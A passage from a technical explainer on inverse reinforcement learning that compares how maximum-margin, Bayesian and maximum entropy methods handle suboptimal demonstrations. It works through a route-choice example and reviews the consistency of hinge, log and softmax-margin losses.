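where the sums run over all paths τ and μ̂ is the average feature count of the demonstrations. The standard way to solve this uses Lagrange multipliers, w for the feature counts and κ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w·μ(τ) + κ = 0, and therefore

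P(τ) = exp(w·μ(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·μ(τ′)).

The multipliers w now act as reward weights, and the result is a Boltzmann model over whole paths. It has no separate β, because increasing the weights has the same effect as assuming a more reliable demonstrator.

To find w, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, L(w) = w·μ̂ − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(τ) μ(τ), the feature counts that the model expects, so

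∇L(w) = μ̂ − Σ P(τ) μ(τ).

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. In the example with minutes saved and scenery, suppose the learner starts from the real weights, 1 and 1. Under the model, an average trip saves 9.15 minutes and has 0.56 points of scenery. A driver who takes the motorway nine times and the main road once averages 9.7 minutes and 0.2 points. The gradient is 0.55 for minutes and −0.36 for scenery, so the next step raises the weight on minutes and lowers the one on scenery. MMP's update subtracts the feature counts of a single rival path instead of an average over every path.

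Small samples like this record can also make the weights grow without limit. The driver never used the back lanes, so the model can match the counts exactly only by giving that route probability zero, which no finite weights can do. Ziebart and colleagues train with an algorithm that limits this growth, with an effect similar to penalising large weights.

The learner makes two passes through the states to avoid listing every path. The first pass works backwards from the end of the trip, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. An action's probability is the share of this total that comes from paths beginning with that action. The second pass works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the demonstrator is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected feature counts.

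When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, which they present as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this formula can imply risk-seeking behaviour. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 5, and another gives 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has a weight of 0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9, about 2,204, against e⁵, about 148, for the safe choice. The model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 94% of the time, although the gamble's average reward is only 1. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating and predicts 1.8%.

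Another weakness is that the published training algorithm only approximates the expected feature counts in environments with chance events. Snoswell, Singh and Ye reported this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and the original researchers confirmed it to them. An exact version learned better rewards in the paper's experiments.

### Choosing an action or choosing a path

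Bayesian IRL normalises over the actions available in one state, while maximum entropy IRL normalises over all paths. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. At the first junction, one road is path 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits into paths 1 and 2. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The model that normalises over actions splits the probability equally at each junction, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The split is different on the return trip from B to A.

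This can even make a worse path the most likely one. If paths 1 and 2 are each worth 10 and path 3 is worth 9.9, at β = 1 the action model gives path 3 a probability of 0.475 and each of the others 0.262. Researchers who model sequences call this problem label bias. A learner that fits the action model to people who choose whole paths could misread their preferences, because the model's predicted frequencies depend on where the road forks as well as on how good each path is.

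The difference comes from the maximum in the Q-value, not from choosing one action at a time. Gleave and Toyer prove that, without chance events, a model that picks one action at a time can reproduce the maximum entropy distribution exactly, but it must replace that maximum with a soft maximum, log Σ exp(Q), which counts every way of continuing. A junction with two equally good paths is then worth log 2 (about 0.69) more than a junction with only one such path. The road to paths 1 and 2 therefore gets a probability of 2/3, and each of the three paths gets 1/3.

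It's less clear which model describes people better. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues showed participants a grid with an obstacle and asked them to choose a path to the goal. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, which were just as good as the original right-hand path and very similar to it. The Boltzmann rule over paths predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. Only 37 people took part in that condition, but the gap was statistically significant. When people treat near-identical paths as one option, a model that counts each path separately overestimates how often they choose the side with more of them. In the three-path example, one third each is a sensible prediction if all the paths differ substantially, but if paths 1 and 2 differ only in the last few metres, 25% for each of them and 50% for path 3 may be more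 accurate.

The path model is easier to fit. In a deterministic environment, a path's reward is linear in the weights and log Z(w) is convex, so L(w) is concave and, as with MMP, the learner cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the action model, Q* is a maximum over policies and therefore convex in the reward. The log-likelihood is then a difference of convex functions, so it may not be concave. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* describes the resulting risk of local optima as a main weakness of the action model, which also predicted taxi routes slightly less well than the path model.

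### Posterior mean or most probable reward

A posterior is a distribution over possible rewards, but a robot usually needs one reward to plan with. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean. They prove in Theorem 3 that the best policy for the mean reward also has the lowest expected regret over the posterior. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. They are wary of the MAP estimate, the single most probable reward, because it may poorly represent a posterior with several peaks.

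Choi and Kim use an example with five states in a row to argue for the MAP estimate over the posterior mean. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a₂ always returns to the first state, s₁. The discount factor is 0.9. The real rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and zero in between, so a₁ is best everywhere. The learner sees the demonstrator choose a₁ in every state. It knows that the three middle rewards are zero and that the other two lie between 0 and 1. The posterior mean makes a₂ the best action in s₁ with Gaussian priors centred on the real rewards, and in both s₁ and s₂ with a uniform prior. The MAP estimate makes a₁ the best action in every state with either prior.

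If a move off either end leaves the demonstrator in place, a₁ is best in s₁ only when the reward in s₅ is at least 3.9 times the reward in s₁. Just 13% of the possible pairs of rewards satisfy this. A Boltzmann likelihood makes the other 87% less probable but doesn't exclude them, and together they move the mean out of the correct region. The Gaussian priors do little to prevent this. Their standard deviation is 1, so restricting them to the range from 0 to 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, far from the real rewards of 0.1 and 1. More data or a higher β would reduce this effect.

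The example is consistent with Theorem 3, which guarantees the best result on average if the prior and likelihood are right. The learner may still act differently from the demonstrator or do badly under a particular reward. Returning to s₁ is a reasonable hedge given how little this learner knows.

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids, using the same likelihood and priors for both. Their figures show the MAP estimate doing consistently better only with the Gaussian prior, which matched the distribution that generated the rewards, although they report that it was consistently better overall. On the smallest problem, with 36 weights, the learned policy's regret was 0.16 with the MAP estimate and 2.21 with the posterior mean. The differences were much smaller on the three larger problems where they could compute both. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate recovered the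 weights less accurately in all four comparisons and had higher regret in one, probably because larger rewards make good actions more probable and a uniform prior doesn't penalize large rewards.

In a simulated car race with an expert who liked speed, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate both put too much weight on speed. The policy learned from the posterior mean took 33 steps to reach the goal and the MAP policy took 25, compared with the expert's 20. The MAP estimate was also much faster to compute on the grids, because it doesn't require thousands of samples.

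Recent Bayesian methods still use the posterior mean but can also use the rest of the distribution. In their 2026 grid tests, Bajgar and colleagues compared the mean-reward policy with a cautious one that maximises the average return over the worst 10% of cases in the posterior. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, the exact sampler's cautious policy scored 62 in those worst cases and its mean-reward policy scored 60. Under the real reward, they scored 76 and 75.

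## Is slack a probability model in disguise?

Slack and Boltzmann probabilities both depend on how a demonstration compares with its alternatives, and a short calculation shows how much they have in common. Let Qmax be the value of the best option, and let Regᵢ = Qmax − Qᵢ be the regret of option i. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choice:

−log P(i) = log Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ) − βQᵢ

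Every term in the sum contains the factor exp(βQmax). Moving it outside the logarithm gives

−log P(i) = β Regᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(−β Regⱼ)

Log loss is therefore β times the regret of the observed choice, plus a log-sum term that depends on the regrets of all the options. The driver's three routes have regrets of 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1 the log-sum term is ln(1 + 0.368 + 0.007) = 0.32, so the log losses are 0.32, 1.32 and 5.32.

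Regret is slack without a margin, so for a fixed reward, both methods give the same measure of how much worse one trip is than another. Under both, a back-lanes trip is worse than a main-road trip by 4.

In the identity, the logarithm of the normaliser is βQmax plus the log-sum term. Slack includes only βQmax, so it depends on the gap between the demonstration and the best option, but not on how many other options are nearly as good.

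This agreement holds for a single decision and for the maximum entropy model, where all paths from the same start share one log-sum term. It doesn't quite hold for Bayesian IRL, which has a separate log-sum term for every state the demonstrator passes through. The three equally good paths in the earlier example all have zero regret, but the path with one junction has a log loss of ln 2, while the paths with two junctions each have a log loss of 2 ln 2. Bayesian IRL assigns these paths a higher loss only because they pass through an extra junction.

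### Why the log-sum term changes the learned reward

Learning involves comparing rewards, and the log-sum term changes with the reward. It equals the logarithm of the number of options when all are equally good, and falls towards zero as one becomes much better than the rest. If the reward is zero everywhere, any trip the driver makes has a log loss of ln 3, about 1.10, and a regret of 0.

Suppose the driver takes the motorway nine times and the main road once. The table shows the average loss per trip when the learner multiplies the driver's real rewards by various numbers, with no penalty on large weights.

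| Multiplier | Regret | Slack with a margin of 1 | Log loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Regret is lowest at zero, where the learner has learned nothing. Log loss is lowest near 2.2, where the model gives the motorway a probability of 90%, matching its share in the record. Slack with a margin is lowest at 1, where the motorway leads the main road by exactly the margin. Like the log-sum term in the Boltzmann model, the margin penalises the all-zero reward, but it leads to a different scale because the designer sets the margin rather than deriving it from the driver's behaviour.

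The log-sum term also affects the choice between rewards that rank the routes differently. The scenic reward that MMP learned from the missed turning values the routes at 10, 11 and 10. Over the ten trips, total regret is 1 under the real reward and 9 under the scenic one. The log-sum terms add 3.2 and 5.5, which gives log losses of 4.2 and 14.5. The difference of 10.3 means that the trips are about 30,000 times more likely under the real reward. Regret accounts for 8 of the 10.3, so most of the evidence against the scenic reward doesn't depend on probabilities, though regret alone can't favour the real reward over a reward of zero.

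This weakness shows up in experiments. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, added random noise to optimal decisions and tried to recover the objective behind them. In one problem, the objective learned by minimising regret stayed close to zero, with an error of 5.50 at both 50 and 1,000 observations. It still led to the right decisions, because its tiny weights happened to have the correct signs. But in a second experiment, on shortest paths through downtown Los Angeles, the same loss led to much worse routes. With two years of data, routes planned from the learned travel times had a relative regret of about 30%, compared with 0.84% for their proposed method.

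A learner can also rule out the all-zero reward directly, as Kim and colleagues do. Li and colleagues tried constraints of this kind, such as fixing the sum of the weights, and found no significant improvement. Their own method instead modifies the planner to choose a mixture x of options and penalizes that choice by λΩ(x), where Ω discourages extreme choices. The loss is regret measured with this modified planner, which is ordinary regret when λ = 0.

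*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) describes the general family of losses. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, show that ordinary regret belongs to this family even when the planner cannot mix options. These losses are never negative, they are convex in the scores, and for a convex Ω they reach zero only when the modified planner reproduces the observed choice. If x is a probability distribution over routes, Ω is minus its entropy and λ is 1/β, the loss is exactly log loss divided by β. Li and colleagues instead set Ω to half the squared length of x. On the three routes, that planner would put everything on the motorway only once the motorway's score led by at least λ, so the loss has a built-in margin of λ. Regret can therefore yield either log loss or a margin loss, depending on which Ω is used to make the planner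 hedge.

### What happens as β grows

Dividing the identity by β gives

−(1/β) log P(i) = Regᵢ + (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−β Regⱼ)

The best option's term in the sum equals 1, and no term is larger than 1. With n options, the last part of the equation therefore lies between 0 and ln(n)/β. It reaches the upper limit when all the options are equally good. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a paper on predicting events, states the same bound for a soft maximum in general.

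As β goes to infinity, log loss divided by β approaches regret. For a main-road trip, whose regret is 1, it is 10.2 at β = 0.1, 1.32 at β = 1, 1.06 at β = 2 and 1.001 at β = 5. Researchers call this the zero-temperature limit because in physics β is one over the temperature.

The required β depends on the number of options. For a choice among eight moves, the gap is at most 2.1/β. A journey of 50 such moves has 8⁵⁰ possible sequences, and the gap can be as large as 104/β. Most of those sequences are usually terrible and add almost nothing to the gap, but a city has many routes nearly as good as the best one. So a demonstrator can look close to perfect at each junction while the path model is still far from its limit.

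The limit also holds only for a fixed reward. If the learner can rescale the reward, it can cancel any change in β. The best multiplier for the ten trips is 2.2 at β = 1, 0.22 at β = 10 and 0.022 at β = 100, and the predicted probabilities are the same each time. As β grows, meaning the demonstrator is modelled as more reliable, the learned reward shrinks towards zero, the same degenerate answer that margin-free slack gives by minimising regret. At every finite β, however, the learned reward still ranks the routes in the same order.

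### Adding a margin to the Boltzmann model

To reach MMP's hinge loss, the learner has to put the margin into the exponent. Gimpel and Smith did this in *Softmax-Margin CRFs* (2010), a paper about labelling text. For a demonstration i with margins mᵢ(j), their softmax-margin loss is

log Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ + mᵢ(j)) − Qᵢ

Replacing the soft maximum, log Σ exp, with an ordinary maximum turns this into the slack formula from MMP. Noah Smith's lecture slides, *Probability and Structure in Natural Language Processing* (2012), put all the cases into one expression, which in the notation used here is

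(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β[Qⱼ − Qᵢ + γ mᵢ(j)])

where γ is the size of the margin and not a discount factor. The table applies it to the driver, with a margin of 1 wherever γ is 1. The last column gives the multiplier of the real rewards that minimises the loss over the ten trips.

| β | γ | Loss | Motorway, main road, back lanes | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Log loss | 0.32, 1.32, 5.32 | 2.2 |
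| ∞ | 0 | Regret | 0, 1, 5 | 0 |
| ∞ | 1 | Hinge loss | 0, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Softmax-margin | 0.70, 2.13, 6.32 | 3.1 |

Softmax-margin is at least as large as both log loss and hinge loss. It exceeds log loss by the logarithm of the average of exp(mᵢ(j)) under the model, and this difference is never negative because the margins are never negative. Gimpel and Smith show that softmax-margin is also at least as large as the average margin under the model, which measures how wrong the model's guesses would be on average.

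The connection with MMP is clearest in the training step. *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction* (Hazan, Schwing and colleagues, 2012) shows that the gradient is the average feature count under a distribution that includes the margins, minus the demonstrated feature count. For a main-road trip at β = 1, this distribution puts 88% of its weight on the motorway, 12% on the main road and 0.6% on the back lanes. As β grows, the motorway's weight approaches 100%, and the update becomes MMP's comparison with the single strongest rival. If several rivals are tied, any mixture of them gives a valid subgradient.

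Without a margin, exp(−loss) is a probability, and its values for the three routes add up to one. With softmax-margin, the values are 0.495, 0.118 and 0.002, which add up to 0.62, and at zero reward the total is 0.47. Minimising this loss is therefore not maximum likelihood for any model of the driver's choices. Gimpel and Smith list a probabilistic interpretation among the method's advantages, and one can put the learned weights back into the Boltzmann formula. But for the ten trips, the margin makes the driver look more reliable than the record shows, because the learned weights give the motorway a probability of 96%, when the driver took it 90% of the time.

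Overconfidence matters less when the aim is to pick the best answer. Gimpel and Smith compared the losses on finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, using the same features for every method. On F1, a standard accuracy score out of 100, softmax-margin scored 85.84, log loss 85.46 and hinge loss 85.28. The perceptron, which corresponds to regret with no margin, scored 83.98. Softmax-margin's lead over each of the other three was statistically significant, but hinge loss's gain over the perceptron, which comes from adding a margin, was about three times as large as softmax-margin's gain over log loss. Smith also tells students in his slides not to expect large differences between these methods on supervised problems. The labels in this task came from careful annotators, so the scores are weak evidence about demonstrators who make mistakes.

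Computing the soft maximum is often harder than computing the maximum. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe max-margin training as a substitute for cases where the likelihood is intractable, and argue that in IRL a good approximation to the likelihood is available. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, the method in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), uses soft maximums for the next H steps and an ordinary route planner for the rest of the journey. With H = ∞ it is maximum entropy IRL, and with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, which allows for a mistake only in the current action. With H = 0 it is MMP, if the reward already includes the margins. Changing H while β stays fixed changes how far ahead the model allows for imperfect choices.

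### Choi and Kim's theorem

Choi and Kim claim a closer relationship in their 2011 paper on MAP estimation. Their Theorem 1 states that several earlier IRL methods, including a version of MMP, are equivalent to finding the MAP estimate in a Bayesian model. To fit these methods into one framework, they replace the Boltzmann likelihood with

P(O | R) ∝ exp(η f(O; R))

where η is a positive scale and f measures how well the reward fits the behaviour. For MMP, f is (V̂ − V*)^q, where V̂ is the average value of the demonstrations and V* is the value of the best policy. The difference V̂ − V* is minus the average regret.

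With q = 1 and a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance σ², the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−η × (average regret) − ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

Maximising this is the same as minimising the average regret plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(ησ²). Since λ = 1/C, the penalty weight C corresponds to ησ², so doubling the confidence in the demonstrator, η, has the same effect on C as doubling the variance of the prior, σ². This helps to explain why C does not measure reliability.

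However, the theorem proves an equivalence only with MMP "without the loss function", a version nobody would want to use. MMP's loss function is the margin, and without a margin no reward can normally beat the all-zero one, which is therefore the MAP estimate whatever the demonstrator does. The Gaussian prior makes this worse because it also peaks at zero. The estimate can be nonzero only if the demonstrations score higher than the best policy does on average. That can happen if chance events favour the demonstrator or if the recording stops before some costs occur, but neither is a sensible basis for a reward.

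Squared slack has a separate problem, which is a sign error in the proof printed in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015). The last step changes the maximum of (V̂ − V*)^q minus a penalty into the minimum of (V* − V̂)^q plus the penalty. This is valid for q = 1, but for q = 2 squaring removes the minus sign, so the likelihood as written increases with regret. With η = 1, a back-lanes trip has a likelihood proportional to exp(25), while a perfect trip has exp(0). The squared regret and the penalty also both grow with the square of the reward's scale, so the posterior either peaks at zero or keeps rising as the rewards grow. Negating the squared regret repairs the step, but the estimate then returns to zero, as it does for q = 1.

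A deeper difficulty is that the proportionality sign omits a normaliser that changes with the reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's equation 3. For the three routes, the sum of exp(−regret) is 1.37 under the real reward and 3 under the all-zero reward. Dividing by this sum adds exactly the log-sum term to the loss. The all-zero reward then no longer fits every record perfectly, but the method is now a Boltzmann model rather than MMP.

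The Bayesian reading still fails when the margin is restored. With a margin of 1, the sum of exp(−slack) is 1.14 under the real rewards and 0.86 when they are halved, so it is still not normalised. One can call exp(−slack) a pseudo-likelihood and MMP's solution its MAP estimate, as one can for any loss with a penalty on the weights. But the pseudo-posterior is not the probability of a reward given the driver's behaviour, because it is not derived from a model of that behaviour. The theorem's entry for maximum entropy IRL does not have this problem, because there f is the logarithm of a normalised probability.

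### Mixing the two losses

If hinge loss and log loss do different jobs, a learner could use some of each. Shi, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction*, propose

α × (log loss) + (1 − α) × (hinge loss)

where α lies between 0 and 1. They write the hinge loss in terms of the model's probabilities as 1 − ln(p/p′), or zero if that is negative, where p is the probability of the observed option and p′ is that of its strongest rival. For the driver, this is the slack with a margin of 1. At α = 0.5 and β = 1, the losses for the three routes are 0.16, 1.66 and 5.66.

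The mixture is convex and penalises the all-zero reward, but its probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies. For the ten trips, the best multiplier at α = 0.5 is 1.4, which gives the motorway a probability of 80%. Pure log loss gives the correct 90%. Shi and colleagues report that the mixture typically does at least as well as either loss alone on tasks such as text chunking and recognising human actions, where the goal is to choose the right label.

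Their main theorem concerns whether the hybrid ranks the most common choice first when there is unlimited data. Hinge loss alone can fail to do so when no option accounts for at least half of the choices. According to the theorem, the hybrid succeeds if some option does, or if

α > 1 − (D₁ − D₂)/(1 − 2D₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are the frequencies of the most common and second most common options. For a driver who takes the three routes on 40%, 35% and 25% of trips, α has to be above 0.75.

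The condition is not always enough. If the frequencies are 45%, 30% and 25%, the right-hand side is −0.5, so any α should work, including α = 0, which is pure hinge loss. But giving the most common route a lead of k over the other two, for k up to 1, reduces the hinge loss by k on 45% of trips and increases it by k on the other 55%. The average loss rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1k, and the best solution is a three-way tie. Allowing α = 0 here also contradicts the paper's statement that hinge loss is inconsistent whenever every option falls below one half. The proof covers only two-way ties for first place. For these frequencies, α has to be above about 0.46, so nearly half of the mixture must be log loss before the learner can identify the driver's favourite route.

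## Can slack express how suboptimal a demonstration is?

Slack measures how far a single demonstration falls short, but it does not use how often a demonstrator errs to estimate how strong their preference is. An MMP learner can infer exactly the same reward from a driver who takes the best road 60% of the time as from one who takes it 99% of the time. If the share drops to 40%, the learner may infer no preference at all.

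### What one slack value records

The driver's three routes have slacks of 0, 2 and 6, and the back-lanes trip is the worst, with a slack of 6. Slack is measured in units of the learned reward, so slacks are only comparable between trips scored with the same weights.

Each demonstration gets one slack value, so if the margins are the same, a long drive with one blunder that lowers the reward by 6 has the same slack as a drive with six slips that each lower it by 1. A Boltzmann model over paths also scores a drive by its total reward, but it gives every turn a probability as well, so an observer can see which turn was surprising.

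Slack also mixes regret with the margin. If the margin differs between pairs of routes, a slack of 3 could come from a route that ties for best with a very different one (regret 0, margin 3), or from a route that is 2 worse than a similar one (regret 2, margin 1). Once the learner has a reward, it can easily separate the two by running the planner again without the margin and calculating the regret directly.

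A bigger limitation is that slack doesn't give probabilities. A slack of 6 for the back lanes could describe a driver who takes them on one trip in ten or one in a thousand. Ziebart and colleagues describe MMP as able to predict new paths but "incapable of density estimation", which means it can't give the probability of a path. Someone could put MMP's rewards into the Boltzmann formula, but they would then have to fit β to the driver's record separately, which means using log loss again.

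### The same reward for 60% and 99%

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between three roads, A, B and C, at a junction. They take A on a fraction p of trips and split the rest evenly between B and C. The learner fits a separate reward for each road with a margin of 1, and the penalty on large weights is too small to matter. Giving B and C different rewards can't reduce the loss, because the two roads are equally common and the hinge loss is convex. We can therefore give them the same reward, and let k be the learned reward of A minus that shared reward.

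A trip by A misses its margin by 1 − k, or by nothing once k reaches 1. On a trip by B or C the strongest rival is A, so the slack is 1 + k. The expected hinge loss is therefore

H(k) = p × max(0, 1 − k) + (1 − p)(1 + k), for k ≥ 0.

For k between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)k, which falls as k grows if p is above one half and rises if p is below it. For k above 1, the loss is (1 − p)(1 + k), which rises with k. For negative k, it is 1 + p|k|, so going below 0 doesn't help. The best lead is therefore 1 when A has a majority and 0 when it has less than half.

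Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies. The odds of A against B are exp(βk), so k = (1/β) ln(2p/(1 − p)).

| Share of trips by A, B, C | H(k) for k from 0 to 1 | Lead of A from hinge loss | Lead of A from log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1 − 0.98k | 1 | 5.29/β |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1 − 0.2k | 1 | 1.10/β |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 1 + 0.2k | 0 | 0.29/β |

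β sets the unit of the log-loss estimates but doesn't affect their ratio. If the drivers are equally reliable, the one who takes A 99% of the time has a preference 4.8 times as strong as the one who takes it 60% of the time. Hinge loss gives A a lead of 1 for both drivers, because that is the margin the designer chose.

Information about size is lost even when there are only two roads. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2022) shows that, with two options, the score that minimises hinge loss is the same for every probability of choosing the better option between one half and one. If a driver takes the better road on 51% of trips, hinge loss therefore gives that road a learned lead of 1, while log loss gives it a lead of 0.04/β.

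A heavy penalty on the weights changes this a little. With one weight per road, the lead that minimises MMP's objective is 1.5C(2p − 1), capped at 1. At C = 0.5 the lead is 0.15 for the 60% driver and 0.74 for the 99% driver, so it now depends on the frequencies as well as on C. At 40% the lead is zero for every C.

### When no option has a majority

The 40% case is an example of a known problem in classification, where a program learns to assign labels from examples. A loss is Fisher consistent if, with unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, minimising it gives the highest score to the most common option. Log loss has this property. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) examines several versions of the hinge loss for more than two options. The version in the table above, which uses a constant margin and counts only the strongest rival, is consistent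 only when some option has a majority. Without a majority, putting the most common option ahead raises the loss on more trips than it lowers it on, as in the earlier example with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%.

*On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) gives a general test for consistency. If one setting of the scores minimises the loss for several sets of frequencies, every option it ranks first must be among the most common in each set. The hinge loss fails this test because the three-way tie minimises it for both 40/30/30 and 30/40/30, so nobody can tell from the learned scores alone which road the driver prefers. Tewari and Bartlett found that many natural extensions of two-option methods lose consistency in this way.

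Tuning C can't fix this problem. Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, prove this using an example with one situation and three options, much like the junction. The three-way tie minimises the hinge loss, and it also minimises the penalty on the weights because all its weights are zero, so it is the solution for every value of C. They also ran a test with 500 noisy examples in which the correct label had a probability of 40% and the other two had 30% each. At every value of C they tried, the hinge loss that counts only the strongest rival did no better than guessing.

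In the same test, a hinge loss that adds up the shortfalls against all rivals did well. Dong's version of slack does this by using a separate slack variable for every action not taken. At the junction, its expected loss is 2p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(2 + k) for k up to 1. At p = 0.4 this is 2 − 0.2k, which is lowest when A leads by 1. But the summed version isn't consistent either. If the driver takes roads A, B and C on 40%, 35% and 25% of trips, the loss is lowest, at 1.75, when A and B tie and each leads C by 1. Putting A alone in front by 1 gives a loss of 1.80.

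Doğan and colleagues compared nine methods on standard data sets and found that most performed about equally well when the models were flexible. One exception was the Abalone data set, where the strongest-rival version labelled 21% of examples correctly and the summed version 28%, which no other method exceeded. With simple linear models, though, these two versions did best overall, ahead of several methods that are consistent in theory. Inconsistency seems to do the most damage when the right answer is very uncertain, which is also when a learner most needs to allow for error.

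### Repairing the hinge loss

A designer can try to restore consistency by choosing a different margin. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach prove that, with more than two options, the margin L has to be a distance and has to satisfy a strict condition. For any three options y₁, y₂ and y₃, there must be an option z, possibly one of the three, that lies exactly between each pair:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the other two pairs.

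A constant margin fails this condition. All options are 1 apart, so only y₁ or y₂ can lie between y₁ and y₂, and no single option works for all three pairs. Squared differences also fail it because they aren't distances. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the condition holds, and that hinge loss is consistent, when the options are points on a tree and the margin is the distance along its branches. They leave open whether the condition is enough for consistency in general.

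Options arranged in a line are the simplest tree. Suppose a driver chooses a slow, medium or fast speed on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips, and the margin is the number of steps between two speeds. Hinge loss now has a clear minimum, but it scores the medium speed highest, with a lead of 1 over each of the others. This counts as consistent because the goal is now to find the speed with the smallest average distance from the driver's choices, which is 0.7 steps for medium, 0.9 for slow and 1.1 for fast. That goal is sensible for a robot copying the driver, but as an account of what the driver wants, the result ranks the speed they choose most often second.

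Other repairs keep the margin and change the maximum in the loss. Liu proposed either limiting the size of the scores or capping the hinge loss, although a capped loss is no longer convex. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach proposed a "restricted" version. The usual hinge loss compares the observed option with the strongest mixture of options, which is always a single option. The restricted version considers only mixtures for which the observed option would be the best single guess. With a constant margin, those are the mixtures in which no option is more common than the observed one. The restricted loss is consistent for a constant margin but not for squared differences.

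The max-min loss allows every mixture, but replaces the margin with the average mismatch that would remain after the best single guess. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020) proves that this loss is consistent and gives a training algorithm. Each basic step takes no more computation than finding the strongest rival in ordinary hinge training. For the restricted loss, the 2022 paper leaves open whether an efficient search exists for problems with very many options.

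At the junction, both repaired losses give A a lead of 1 at 40%, 60% and 99%. They recover the order of the options, but the size of the lead is still the margin the designer chose. The proof for the max-min loss shows this, since the scores that loss recovers are minus each option's margin from the best one. To learn the size of the lead from frequencies, a learner needs a loss that responds to probabilities.

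### Why routes are harder, and what helps

One option often has more than half the probability when someone chooses between a few actions, but rarely when they choose a whole route. The 2020 paper makes the same point about all structured outputs, since the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. As a rough indication of scale, the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues gave recorded taxi trips an average log-probability of −6.85, or about 1 in 940, even though it considered only a set of reasonably good paths. This is the model's estimate, not a count of what drivers did, and short trips have fewer alternatives. But for a typical trip across a city, no single path is likely to have a probability close to one half.

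MMP's own margin grows with the difference between two paths, which removes much of the difficulty. Suppose a drive has ten junctions with two roads at each, and the driver takes the better road 90% of the time, independently at each junction. The driver then takes the best complete route on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of trips. Let k be the amount by which the better road's learned reward exceeds the other's at every junction.

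With a constant margin of 1 between routes and a lead k below 1, a trip with no mistakes has slack 1 − k, and a trip with e ≥ 1 mistakes has slack ek + 1. The average number of mistakes is 1, so the expected loss is 1 + k − 0.35k, or 1 + 0.65k. This loss is smallest when the lead is zero, so the learner infers no preference even though the driver is right nine times out of ten.

If the margin instead counts the roads that differ between two routes, both the margin and the reward are sums over junctions. The hinge loss then splits into ten losses, one per junction, each equal to 0.9(1 − k) + 0.1(1 + k), or 1 − 0.8k. Each has its minimum at k = 1, so the learner ranks the better road first at every junction. The minimum would still be at k = 1 if the driver were right only 60% of the time, when the best route makes up just 0.6% of trips. Log loss would give the better road a lead of 2.20/β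 at 90% and 0.41/β at 60%.

The learner can still fail with a margin. If each junction had three roads with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, each of the separate losses would have its minimum at zero. Overlap between routes also matters. When three equally long routes share no roads, no fourth route of that length can lie halfway between every pair of them, so the 2022 condition fails. A margin that counts differing roads is then the same for every pair, like the constant margin at the junction.

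Shared features also help because evidence from one place can reveal a preference in another. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver cares only about time and, in each of two towns, chooses between one fast road and two slower ones. In the first town the fast road saves 1 minute, and the driver takes it 40% of the time. In the second it saves 7 minutes, and the driver takes it 79% of the time. A learner with a single weight for minutes finds no preference for the fast road from the first town alone. With equal numbers of trips from both towns, it sets the weight to 1/7, which gives the fast road a lead of 1 in the second town and 1/7 in the first. The order is right in both towns and the ratio of the leads is correct, but that ratio comes from the recorded minutes, not from how often the driver chose each road.

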